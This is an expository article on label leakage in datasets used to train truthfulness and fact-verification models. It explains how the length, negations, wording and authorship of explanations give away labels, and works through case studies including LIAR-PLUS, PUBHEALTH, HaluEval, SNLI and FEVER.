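# Label Leakage Through Explanation Length and Style in Truthfulness Training Data

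## What is label leakage in truthfulness data?

Label leakage is a flaw in training data in which a feature irrelevant to the task reveals the correct label. In truthfulness data, which teach models to judge whether claims are true, that feature is often the length or style of the explanation attached to a claim. One training example might pair the claim that water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain with the label *true* and the explanation "Air pressure falls with height, and the boiling point falls with it." Another might pair the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the label *false* and the explanation "Absolutely not. Although countless books and quiz shows have repeated this story for decades, there is no truth whatsoever in it: the wall is only a few metres wide, the Moon is nearly 400,000 kilometres away, and no human eye could ever pick out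 something so narrow from so far away."

Both explanations give a sound reason, but the second is four times as long and has an emphatic opening and several negations. If thousands of other examples follow the same pattern, a model can score well by learning that long, indignant texts go with false claims, without learning anything about air pressure or walls.

A *veracity model* is any model trained to judge truth. The term covers claim classifiers, answer verifiers, detectors of hallucinations (fluent inventions by a language model), and probes, which are small classifiers that read another model's internal activations. An *explanation* is text that accompanies a claim or question and supports a verdict or answer. Some datasets contain only answers, which can leak labels in the same way. A *surface feature* is a property that a program can count without understanding the text, such as the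 number of words, negations or hedges like "possibly". If longer texts in the data are more often false, length is a *confound*, meaning that its effect cannot be separated from the effect of truth using those data alone.

A *shortcut* is a rule that a model may learn from such a feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Leakage is a property of the data, not the trained model, so a particular model may not learn a shortcut even from a dataset that leaks badly.

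### The verdict, the wording and the author

The crudest leak is an explanation that restates or paraphrases the label. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses "label leakage" only for this case. In one of its examples, the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The relevant facts are that Chuck Norris is a person and that people can ride horses. The leaky explanation is "The answer is True."

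Jiang and colleagues used a dataset of such yes-or-no questions to measure how much each kind of text improved a model's prediction of the label over the question alone. With no correction for leakage, the facts scored 0.121 and the bare verdict scored 0.673, close to the ceiling of about 0.69 for an evenly split yes-or-no label. The facts and the verdict together also scored 0.673, so adding the facts to the verdict produced no measurable improvement.

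Deleting the words "true" and "false" does not remove this leak, because many other words and phrases also reveal the verdict. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), a study of how language models justify fact-checking verdicts, masks a list that also includes "refuted", "unsupported", "inaccurately", "no evidence" and "impossible to verify". Some of these are awkward to remove. For example, "no evidence" can be a stock phrase for *false*, but it can also mean that somebody searched and found nothing.

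Wording and length can correlate with the verdict even when no phrase states it. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audits truthfulness benchmarks with six surface features that can be measured without knowing the subject: whether an answer opens with a negation, its number of negations, its rate of hedging words, its word count, its average word length and the variety of its vocabulary. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines sentiment, subjective style, topic and perplexity (how predictable a text is to a language model) as other possible shortcuts in misinformation detectors. A program cannot simply count these, but a trained classifier can estimate them.

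The label may also depend on who wrote the text. MedHallu, a benchmark of medical hallucinations, pairs a reference conclusion from a research dataset with a false answer written by a language model. Any feature that distinguishes the model's prose from the reference text also distinguishes the false answers from the true ones.

Authors leave recognisable traces in their writing. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) describes a classifier that sorts evidence by the type of source it came from. The classifier assigned 98.5% of the justifications in LIAR-PLUS, a dataset built from a fact-checking website, to the fact-checker class. If a dataset paired one label with fact-checkers' prose and the other with encyclopedia prose, it would therefore be easy to sort without checking any facts. Trimming all the texts to equal length would not help much, since length is only one of the traces an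 author leaves. The result does not establish a leak in LIAR-PLUS itself, where justifications for true and false claims come from the same website.

Unlike these cues, evidence bears on the specific claim. The width of the Great Wall is relevant to whether anyone could see it from the Moon, regardless of how long the explanation is or whether a journalist or a machine wrote it. A phrase like "Absolutely not" would fit equally well under any false claim in the dataset.

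Leakage is not always easy to distinguish from legitimate signal, though. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, has many correct answers that contain a negation, but Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer is often the appropriate reply to a misconception. Explanations can also predict the label for good reason. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) distinguishes evidence, which is good if it helps produce a correct verdict, from justification, which must explain how the evidence led to the verdict, including the assumptions and reasoning. A justification that gave no hint of its conclusion would be a poor one. Explanations therefore shouldn't be stripped of everything that predicts the label, and separate tests are needed to tell legitimate signal from leakage.

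### Four designs of training data

Many datasets take their explanations from professional fact-checkers, who write them after reaching a verdict. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, describes a close parallel in medicine. One of the inputs to a tool for predicting sepsis was whether the patient had been prescribed antibiotics. Doctors typically prescribe those after diagnosing sepsis, so the input was a proxy for the outcome. A fact-checker's explanation is likewise a proxy for the verdict, and it doesn't exist yet for new claims, which are where a veracity model would be useful.

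All three leaks can enter here. Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, found that justifications from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, end with a statement about the claim's veracity, usually "We rate the claim" followed by the label. The earlier LIAR-PLUS dataset omits such sentences, which would have made its classification task trivial. Russo and colleagues kept them because they wanted to generate explanations. The same web pages thus produced one dataset that is safer for training a classifier and another whose text usually includes the label.

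Labels can also leak when a dataset mixes websites. In Russo and colleagues' data, justifications average 114 tokens (words and punctuation marks) on PolitiFact and 30 on the British site Full Fact. If a developer took mostly false claims from PolitiFact and mostly true ones from Full Fact, a justification's length would indicate its website and therefore its likely label, even if neither site wrote differently about true and false claims.

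Paired answers prevent some label leakage. The binary-choice version of TruthfulQA pairs each of 790 questions with one correct and one incorrect answer, so the labels balance exactly and a question's topic doesn't help predict them. Labels can still leak through differences in how people or models produced the correct and incorrect answers. In HaluEval's question-answering data, for instance, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3.

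A more elaborate design gives every claim an explanation for each verdict. In *Entailed Opinion Matters*, Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort the evidence for a claim into supporting and refuting sentences, then write one justification for the claim and one against it. A smaller classifier then predicted the label from the claim and both justifications. Since every claim comes with both, the classifier cannot infer the label just from the presence of a refuting justification.

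The two texts can still differ in ways that correlate with the label. When the evidence contained nothing to support one side, the language model wrote that side's justification from its own stored knowledge, and a justification based on little material may well be vaguer or shorter. Kumar and colleagues report that their classifier attended strongly to terms such as "false" and "disputes the claim" on false claims, and to phrases such as "supported by multiple sources" on true claims. They take this as a sign that the classifier relies on grounded support rather than spurious cues. A classifier that had learned which of the two texts sounds more confident would be just as likely to attend to these phrases.

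Another of their results raises the same doubt. On LIAR-RAW, a dataset with six grades of truth, the classifier reached a macro-F1 (an accuracy-like score that weights every label equally) of 0.48 on claims with no evidence sentences. A classifier that saw only the claims scored 0.24 over the whole test set. The two figures cover different sets of claims, but the gap suggests that the justifications contained information from outside the supplied evidence. That information may have come from facts the language model learned in training, which would be legitimate, or from the tone in which it argued for the side it favored.

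A model forced to defend a wrong verdict also tends to write text with recognizable flaws. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* reports a manual review of about 50 such justifications, which found logical errors, selective use of evidence, invented facts, and texts that pointed to a different verdict from the one they were meant to support. A veracity model trained on this text may learn to spot bad arguments, which is useful, or it may learn the habits of a particular model instructed to argue badly, which is a shortcut. Its score on that dataset would look the same in either case.

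The fourth design is the preference pair, which holds two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a person or an AI system preferred. Developers use these pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores responses to help train another model or select among its outputs. If raters choose the longer or more confident response when they cannot check the facts, a developer who treats the preferred response as the true one will have truth labels that partly reflect length or confidence. Deleting tell-tale phrases from the responses would not correct those labels.

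### How much a gap of thirty words gives away

The usual way to look for a leak is to train a *partial-input baseline*, a classifier that is given only part of each example. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure, which is to choose which part to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. For truthfulness data, the part kept might be the explanation without the claim. A high score suggests a leak but doesn't prove one, because an explanation full of good evidence will also predict the label.

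A low score from a partial-input baseline doesn't show that a dataset is free of leakage either. Feng and colleagues built a dataset in which one code word in the first text and another in the second jointly gave away the label, while neither word did so alone. A baseline given only one text performed at chance, even though a model given both could predict every label. Something similar could happen if explanations repeated the claim word for word only when it was true, because a classifier that isn't given the claim can't detect the repetition.

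The simplest baseline uses only explanation length, and its predictive power is easy to calculate. Suppose that explanations average 60 words for true claims and 90 for false ones, that both lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30, and that the two labels are equally common. The scale is realistic, since *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020) reports that justifications in LIAR-PLUS average 89 words. The means then differ by d = (90 − 60)/30 = 1 standard deviation.

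The best rule that uses only length sets a threshold at 75 words, halfway between the two averages, and classifies a claim as true if its explanation is shorter. An explanation of a true claim falls below 75 words if its length is less than half a standard deviation above the average for true claims. This happens with probability Φ(0.5), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An explanation of a false claim is longer than 75 words with the same probability, so the rule is right with probability Φ(d/2) = 69%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

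Accuracy can be a misleading measure of leakage when one label is more common than the other. If nine claims in ten are true, a classifier that always answers "true" is right 90% of the time without having learned anything. The *AUC* (area under the curve) avoids this problem because it does not depend on how common each label is. It is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, it is the probability that a random explanation of a false claim is longer than a random explanation of a true one. The difference between the two lengths averages 30 words and has a standard deviation of 30 × √2, or about 42, so the AUC is Φ(d/√2) = 0.76. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) derives this formula for two normal distributions.

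Real explanation lengths are not quite normally distributed. The normal distribution in the example would give about 2% of the true claims an explanation of fewer than zero words. In simulations by Austin and Steyerberg, the formula still predicted the AUC fairly well for some skewed distributions. It was least accurate for log-normal distributions, which have a long tail of high values.

Paired answers are more exposed to label leakage through length than single ones. A model choosing between two answers can pick the shorter one without needing a length threshold, and it will be right 76% of the time if the two lengths are independent. If the lengths have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the same 30-word gap yields 84%, because the difference between the two lengths varies less.

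Several weak cues can also combine to leak the label. For normally distributed features with the same spread in both classes, *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) gives the lowest possible error rate as Φ(−Δ/2), where Δ is the combined gap across all features. When the features are independent, Δ is the square root of the sum of their squared gaps. A classifier using one cue with a gap of 0.5 would reach only 60% accuracy, but with four such independent cues, Δ is 1 and accuracy rises to 69%, the same as the length rule. A developer who checked each cue separately might judge all four acceptable.

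A rule based on length keeps its accuracy as long as new data resemble the old. If the new data have no gap in length, its accuracy drops to 50%. If the relation reverses, so that true claims get the 90-word explanations and false ones the 60-word ones, the same threshold is right only 31% of the time. A model that also uses the evidence would lose less accuracy, so the size of the drop is one way to find out what a model has learned. Wan and colleagues construct similar reversals, for example by training detectors mostly on gloomy misinformation and cheerful real news and then testing them on the opposite pairing.

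## Why do explanations of true and false claims differ in length and style?

Fact-checkers tend to argue against false claims but only report true ones. *From Fragments to Facts* (Bansal, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes this contrast in a dataset of 10,000 Hindi news items, half of them fake, from three Indian fact-checking outlets. The researchers read the explanations for real news and found that many only summarized the story, without stating that it was accurate. The explanations for fake news were "far more detailed and explicit". The fact-checkers rejected the story outright, then gave counter-evidence, checked the sources and explained their reasoning. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fact-checking sites see little need to justify true news because they regard it as self-evident.

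This is an impression from reading, with no counts to support it. The paper's appendix gives average lengths by author but not by verdict. The explanations from the fact-checking sites average 124.7 tokens, but that figure pools fake and real news and appears to include real-news explanations that a language model had already rewritten. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* likewise gives a single average length for the justifications in LIAR-PLUS, and Russo and colleagues give one for LIAR++, which they derived from LIAR-PLUS. None of these averages is split by verdict, so they don't show how many words the habit adds.

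Fact-checkers have good reasons to write long refutations. According to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, calling a claim false often fails to persuade readers, so fact-checkers have to convince them of a particular reading of the evidence. The survey also repeats a 2012 warning that a bare denial can strengthen the false belief. That warning now looks overstated, since the meta-analyses cited in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that corrections can reduce belief in false claims.

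Refuting a claim can also take more steps than confirming it. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, studied how the American fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes handled 100 false claims. They set aside 25 that involved scam pages, doctored images and the like. The fact-checkers had found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 of the other 75 cases. In 49, the fact-checkers had to trace the claim to its source, then show that the source was unreliable or did not support it.

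One of these claims was that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. No document stated that vaccine production would spare the sharks, so the fact-checkers had to explain that the claim rested on the false premise that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. A fact-checker confirming a true claim about unemployment, by contrast, may only need to cite the official figure. Glockner and colleagues did not measure the length of the articles, but explaining both the truth and the origin of the error takes space.

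### Where the true examples come from

Fact-checkers also publish few true verdicts. Wack and Warren examined about 116,000 claims from 39 fact-checking organizations and found that only 8% were rated true. The share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. At Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, the share was 74%, so the scarcity elsewhere seems to reflect which claims fact-checkers choose to check. Developers who want a balanced dataset therefore have too few true examples, and many look for them in another kind of text.

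In *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, Kotonya and Toni (2020) compiled PUBHEALTH, a dataset of 11,832 health claims, from fact-checking sites, a site that reviews health journalism, and two news agencies, the Associated Press and Reuters. They assumed that the agencies' headlines were true and used the summary of each news story as its explanation. The agencies supplied 4,103 of the 6,176 true claims and no claims with any other label.

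The journalists who wrote the news agencies' summaries were not explaining a verdict. Kotonya and Toni acknowledge that they did not control for the purpose of the texts they labeled as explanations, which varied widely between websites. Someone who recognized the news agencies' summaries could call those claims true and the rest not true, and would be right about 82% of the time, compared with 52% for always answering "true".

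Two of their examples show that explanations of true and false claims can differ even when they are similar in length. The explanation for a true headline about deaths from a contaminated drug reports in 33 words that a bereaved man appealed to lawmakers on Tuesday. The explanation for the false claim that the cartoon *Peppa Pig* raises the risk of autism takes 29 words. It describes a supposed Harvard study, then adds that neither the study nor its author exists. The explanation for the true headline contains no such judgment.

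### What a filter for verdict words misses

LIAR-PLUS, unlike LIAR++, leaves out PolitiFact's closing statement of the verdict. To build LIAR-PLUS, Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan (2018, *Where is your Evidence*) took the summary at the end of each PolitiFact article, or the last five sentences if it had no summary, and removed the sentence with the verdict and related words.

This kind of filter catches formulas such as "We rate the claim False" only if the right words are on its list. In the notes accompanying the data, Alhindi and colleagues report that they lengthened the list for a second version after realizing they had missed a few words. The results in their paper come from the first version.

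Some phrases that reveal the label got past the filter, even in the paper's own examples. The justification for a false claim about American taxes includes "prove him wrong", and the one for a half-true claim about education cuts includes "exaggerates". A third, for a mostly false claim, includes the phrase "contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts", which nearly matches the wording of PolitiFact's definition of its "Mostly False" rating.

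The text left after filtering still helped even a simple model. Alhindi and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word it receives. Adding the justification to the claim raised the model's F1 score from 0.61 to 0.67 on the true-or-false task and from 0.25 to 0.37 on PolitiFact's six-grade scale.

Alhindi and colleagues credit the model's correct answer on the tax claim to a sentence in the justification that contradicts the claim. However, a model that only adds up word weights cannot detect a contradiction between two texts. Its improvement must have come from words that favor one verdict regardless of the claim. Some of these words may be left over from the verdict, such as "wrong", and others may belong to topics that politicians are more often mistaken about.

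In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, a language model predicted the six truthfulness grades better from the filtered justifications than from the rest of the article (a macro-F1 of 0.443 against 0.313). The rest of the article averages 904 words and gives the evidence at much greater length, so the justifications may have worked better because they contain conclusions. Their shorter length could also explain the result, since the model could process only 512 word pieces at a time and had to process the articles in overlapping chunks.

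Glockner and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how much pattern-matching can miss. They studied MultiFC, which combines claims from 26 fact-checking organizations with evidence from web searches. They searched the evidence for web addresses and phrases that indicated an existing fact-check, and these patterns flagged 69.7% of 16,244 misinformation claims. They then read the evidence for 100 unflagged claims and found that 32 also had evidence that revealed the verdict.

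Deleting whole sentences can also remove good evidence. A filter that looks for "false" would delete a sentence about a medical test's rate of false positives, even though that sentence might be useful. If explanations of false claims contain more words from the list, the filter will also shorten them more than the others, which could narrow an existing gap in length or create a new one. The paper on LIAR-PLUS does not report whether this happened.

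### Questions that invite a "no"

In question-answering data, the form of the question can determine which answer contains a negation. If a TruthfulQA question asks whether a popular misconception is true, the correct answer will naturally begin with "No".

A small change of wording can create or remove this pattern. One TruthfulQA question asks what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds, and a correct answer, that the seeds pass through the digestive system, contains no negation. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, reused the question in a study of lying, but asked people whether they believed that eating the seeds would cause indigestion, which makes the true answer "no" even though the fact is the same.

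Some misconceptions are themselves denials. TruthfulQA also asks whether organic farming uses pesticides. Many people think it doesn't, so the correct answer begins with "Yes". It adds that organic farming "may use natural pesticides", a hedge that a confident wrong answer would lack.

Velutharambath and colleagues also wrote pairs of true and false statements, which show that differences in length and style depend heavily on the particular misconception. In one pair, the true statement is that camels store fat in their humps, and the false one that they store water. The two sentences have the same length and structure, so surface features don't indicate which is true. In another pair, the popular belief is "Gluten-free bread has health benefits", while the more accurate version is that it is only better for people who are gluten intolerant. The accurate version is twice as long because it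 includes a condition.

Negations can indicate opposite labels in different datasets. A fact-checker who writes that a study does not exist is explaining why a claim is *false*, while someone who answers that watermelon seeds do not cause indigestion is giving a *true* answer. Both sentences correctly deny a mistake, but the label applies to the mistake in the first dataset and to the denial in the second. A veracity model that learned from the first dataset to associate negations with falsehood would do worse than chance on the second if it relied on that rule alone.

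### Answers that models write to order

Many developers now use a language model to write the false examples, which is enough to explain the length gap in HaluEval's question-answering data. A reference answer may be just a name or a date, while a model prompted for a plausible false answer often writes a whole sentence.

However, the model's text is sometimes shorter. Bansal and colleagues had three language models judge each Hindi news item and explain their verdicts, and used the results as examples of poor explanations. The models' texts averaged between 98 and 112 tokens, compared with 124.7 for explanations from fact-checking sites. The prompt asked for a detailed paragraph without extraneous information. Another prompt could have produced longer texts, so which text is longer depends partly on the developer's choice of prompt.

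The Hindi data also show that a "rejected" text is not necessarily false. Bansal and colleagues put every machine-written explanation in the rejected group, whatever its verdict. In one example, they agree with the verdict of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but fault its explanation for lacking precision and depth. This grouping suits their purpose of training models to write better explanations, but a developer who reused the two groups as true and false examples would be training a detector of machine-written prose.

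A system's design can also tie explanation length to the verdict. *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model* (2024) describes a system that produces two competing justifications, one for "true" and one for "false". If the system predicts that a claim is half true, it combines the two, and the resulting explanation is slightly longer than those for other verdicts. A veracity model trained on these explanations could learn to associate extra length with "half true".

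### More statements, more chances of an error

Length can also be related to truth itself. Hallucination datasets often label a whole answer as false if any part of it is wrong. If each statement independently has a probability *p* of being wrong, an answer with *n* statements has a probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of containing at least one error. When *p* is 2%, this probability is 10% for an answer with 5 statements and 45% for one with 30.

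In a dataset with equal numbers of 5-statement and 30-statement answers, length alone would separate false answers from true ones with an AUC of 0.72. This is close to the 0.76 in the earlier example, where explanation lengths differ by 30 words on average.

Real errors are not independent, and this usually weakens the effect. A writer who misunderstands one point may make several false statements about it. If statements came in groups of three that were either all true or all false, an answer with 30 statements would contain only ten separate chances of an error, and the probability of at least one error would fall from 45% to 18%. The 2% error rate is also an assumption, and it may change with length, for example if writers say more about subjects they know well.

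The labeling rule also affects whether longer texts are more likely to be labeled false. Bansal and colleagues have a language model pick out up to 15 important sentences and mark each as correct or incorrect, then average the marks into a score. If each sentence has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected score is 0.98 regardless of length. If a developer counted only texts with a perfect score as true, longer texts would fail more often, though the 15-sentence limit would cap the probability of failing at 26%.

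Length is evidence of error in this case, because a longer answer is more likely to contain a mistake. A detector that rates long answers as slightly less likely to be true is therefore partly right, although length does not help it find the mistake. The same adjustment makes no sense for a fact-checker's explanation, because the label applies to the claim, and every sentence in a long refutation of a false claim may be correct.

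### Does lying leave a mark?

False text can be longer or shorter than true text. False answers are longer in HaluEval, but the false statement about gluten-free bread is shorter than the accurate one. One psychological theory predicts that liars write shorter and simpler texts because lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. Other theories predict that liars hedge more, use more negations and use "I" less. If lying reliably had these effects, there would be some justification for using them in a veracity model.

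Velutharambath and colleagues tested this with three collections of short persuasive texts, two in German and one in English. They defined deception by the writer's beliefs rather than by the facts, so someone who argues that the Earth is flat is deceptive only if they don't believe it.

For the first German collection, participants argued for an assigned statement and then reported whether they believed it. Velutharambath and colleagues worried that arguing for a statement might change people's minds, so they changed the procedure for the other two collections. Each participant first picked a statement they strongly believed and gave a reason for believing it. They then wrote one text supporting the statement and another supporting its opposite, in random order, and were promised a bonus for convincing arguments. This produced equal numbers of honest and deceptive texts on the same topics.

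The researchers measured many features of each text, including word count, vocabulary, pronouns, negations and emotional language, and correlated each with deception. They found no significant correlation in any of the three collections. In four older English collections some correlations were significant, but the strongest were only about 0.3. For two equal-sized, normally distributed groups, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a gap of 0.63 standard deviations and an AUC of 0.67.

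Some cues were also associated with honesty in some collections and with deception in others. In a collection of opinions on subjects such as abortion and euthanasia, honest texts were longer than deceptive ones. A commercial text-analysis program gave honest texts higher "authenticity" scores in the two collections of opinions, but gave deceptive texts higher scores in a collection of everyday statements and another of personal plans. Deceptive texts had more varied vocabulary in three of the four older collections, although theory predicts that liars use a narrower range of words. Length may explain some of this, because short texts repeat fewer words.

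Lying may still leave traces in text, even though the new collections showed no significant results. Each contains between 804 and 1,031 texts, and the researchers used a strict threshold because they were testing many features at once, so they could easily have missed correlations of around 0.1. Some correlations this weak were significant in the older collection of everyday statements, which contains 7,168 texts. The participants also risked nothing by lying, so the results may not apply to police interviews or fraud.

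Classifiers can combine many weak cues, so they provide a further test. A fine-tuned language model reached an F1 score of about 0.8 on one of the opinion collections, even on topics absent from its training data. On the new collections, models trained in the same way performed near or below chance. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that the earlier successes probably depended on regularities in how researchers collected the texts rather than general signs of deception.

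Evidence about lying applies only indirectly to veracity data, because the false texts in those datasets are often not lies. Some come from people who sincerely hold a misconception, and others from language models following an instruction. Still, if even deliberate lies do not differ consistently from truthful statements in length or style, there is little reason to expect falsehoods in general to differ. When such a feature strongly separates the labels in a dataset, the first possible cause to check is how its developers collected the texts.

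## What did datasets for inference and fact verification reveal?

The best-documented case of a collection method leaving marks in text comes from *natural language inference* (NLI), a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges how they relate. The hypothesis is *entailed* if it follows from the premise, *contradicted* if it conflicts with the premise, and *neutral* if it does neither. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is entailed, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is contradicted. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise doesn't specify how old the dogs are or why they are running.

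These examples come from the instructions for SNLI (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus), which has about 550,000 pairs of sentences. Its developers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MultiNLI, a later dataset of about 425,000 pairs, used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. The workers therefore knew the label before they wrote anything, much as a fact-checker knows the verdict before writing the explanation.

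In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) examined the words associated with each label and found several shortcuts that workers used to write sentences. To write an entailed sentence, workers replaced something specific with something general, such as a dog with an animal, a guitar with an instrument or an exact number with "at least". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". For a contradiction, they used a negation or named an activity such as sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity shown in a photograph. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the phrase "nobody is" always appeared with the contradiction label.

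Gururangan and colleagues measured the combined effect with a partial-input baseline, here a classifier that sees the hypothesis but not the premise. Their simple classifier, which weighs words and pairs of adjacent words, labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

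Hypothesis length was one of the clues to the label in SNLI. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer were entailed. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Each giveaway word was rare, so most of the classifier's accuracy must have come from combining many weak cues.

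Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on its hard ones. On one of the MultiNLI test sets, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%, respectively. The researchers concluded that such models relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis and that the field had overestimated its progress.

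The gap of more than 20 points fits that conclusion but doesn't settle how heavy the reliance was. A model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored zero on the hard examples, which are the ones that classifier got wrong, so the leading model must have gained a good deal from comparing the two sentences. Easy examples may also be easier for legitimate reasons, since "animal" really is a more general word for "dog". Gururangan and colleagues also point out that most of the models' correct answers came from easy examples, but these made up 67% of SNLI's test set and only slightly more, about 72%, of the best model's correct answers.

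Leaks were common in NLI data, though not universal. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural hypothesis-only classifier on each of ten datasets, and it beat the most-common-label guess on six. Relative to that guess, the largest gains were on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%) and MultiNLI (about 55% against 35%), the only two datasets whose hypotheses people had written specifically for the dataset. In the others, the hypotheses mostly came from existing text or automatic rules.

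One of those other datasets contained hypotheses produced from templates, such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". The classifier scored 86.6% on it without the premises, above the best published result for models that had them. Some of this accuracy may reflect knowledge of the world rather than a flaw in the writing, since a reader could guess that a judge was aware of a dismissal.

The four datasets on which the classifier gained nothing may also contain leaks. They were the four smallest, with 3,400 to 10,000 pairs, and the classifier gave every example the most common label, possibly because it had too little data to find a leak.

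### Claims without evidence

Fact verification has the same structure as NLI, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and evidence in place of the premise. The best-known dataset, FEVER, appeared in 2018. It pairs short claims with sentences from Wikipedia and labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The label is supposed to depend on the evidence, so a classifier that reads only the claims should do little better than guess.

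Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the claims alone. It scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and was only about eight points behind the leading system of the time, which also read the evidence. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, repeated the test with RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. It scored 61.5% on all three labels and 79.1% on the two that remained after they removed claims with too little evidence. With the evidence, RoBERTa scored 88.9% and 92.2%, respectively.

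The main cue was negation. FEVER's annotators made false claims by altering true ones, and the simplest way to do that is to add a negation. In the training set, 83% of claims containing "did not" were refuted, as were 90% in the development set (held-out data for checking models). Many of the other giveaway phrases, such as "failed to", "refused to", "yet to" and "unable to", deny something without using "not". Such phrases are an unreliable guide to truth outside the dataset. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to win a Wimbledon title, which was true until she won one in 2019.

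A claim-only classifier might also score well because pretraining gave it some factual knowledge. To estimate this effect, Schuster and colleagues trained an older type of neural network twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so general knowledge in the representations added only about three points. BERT and RoBERTa had much more pretraining, so knowledge may have helped them more.

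Claims that politicians and others actually made also leak their labels. Thorne and Vlachos found that RoBERTa, given only the claims in LIAR-PLUS, classified them as true or false with 72.6% accuracy. They attribute this to political viewpoints in the data, whereas FEVER's leak came from the annotators' habits.

Adding the second text made RoBERTa slightly worse on LIAR-PLUS, at 70.5%, and its accuracy on the finer truth scale fell from 28.7% to 20.5%. Thorne and Vlachos regard this as expected, because only FEVER requires evidence for its labels. But the justifications in LIAR-PLUS carry information about the verdict, since they improved even the simple word-weight model of Alhindi and colleagues. A problem in training therefore seems more likely to have caused the fall than a lack of information in the text.

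### The symmetric test set

Schuster and colleagues tested whether models trained on FEVER were checking claims against the evidence by building a test set in which the claim alone would not reveal the label. They started with a pair from FEVER, such as the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a passage describing him as one. They then wrote a second pair with the same label but the opposite facts, in this case a claim that he is an American actor and a passage describing him as American.

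Pairing the English claim with the American passage, and the American claim with the English passage, gives two more pairs, both refuted. Every claim and every passage now appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a classifier that reads only one of the two texts must score exactly 50%, whatever cues it uses. The researchers did this for 239 pairs, which gave 956 examples. Two people who labeled a sample of 285 agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases.

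Accuracy fell steeply on the newly written pairs. BERT, which was now given both claim and evidence, fell from 86.2% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the new pairs. The leading FEVER system fell from 81.8% to 58.7%, and a third model from 80.8% to 55.9%.

Part of this fall may be unrelated to wording. One new pair combines the claim that Aristotle did not visit Athens with a passage stating that he never went there, so the correct label is "supported". A model that associates "did not" with "refuted" will get this wrong, but so will a model that relies on stored knowledge that Aristotle studied in Athens rather than on the passage. The second error would be serious in a system meant to follow the evidence it is given, but hardly an error in a model meant to judge whether claims are true.

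Thorne and Vlachos later obtained higher scores on a larger release of the symmetric data, 74.8% for BERT and 78.3% for RoBERTa. Every claim in their version has both a supporting and a refuting passage, so the data must include the original FEVER pairs, which Schuster and colleagues had chosen from those the leading system got right. Including those pairs probably explains some of the difference. RoBERTa's accuracy on these two labels was still about 14 points below the 92.2% it reached on FEVER itself.

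### Do stronger models still need the cues?

The models in the 2018 and 2019 studies are now outdated, and their successors do much better on the hard examples. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning from Others' Mistakes* that BERT scored 84.5% on MultiNLI and 77.0% on the hard split. The best model that Gururangan and colleagues tested had scored 77.0% and 64.1%, so the gap between all examples and hard ones shrank from 12.9 points to 7.5.

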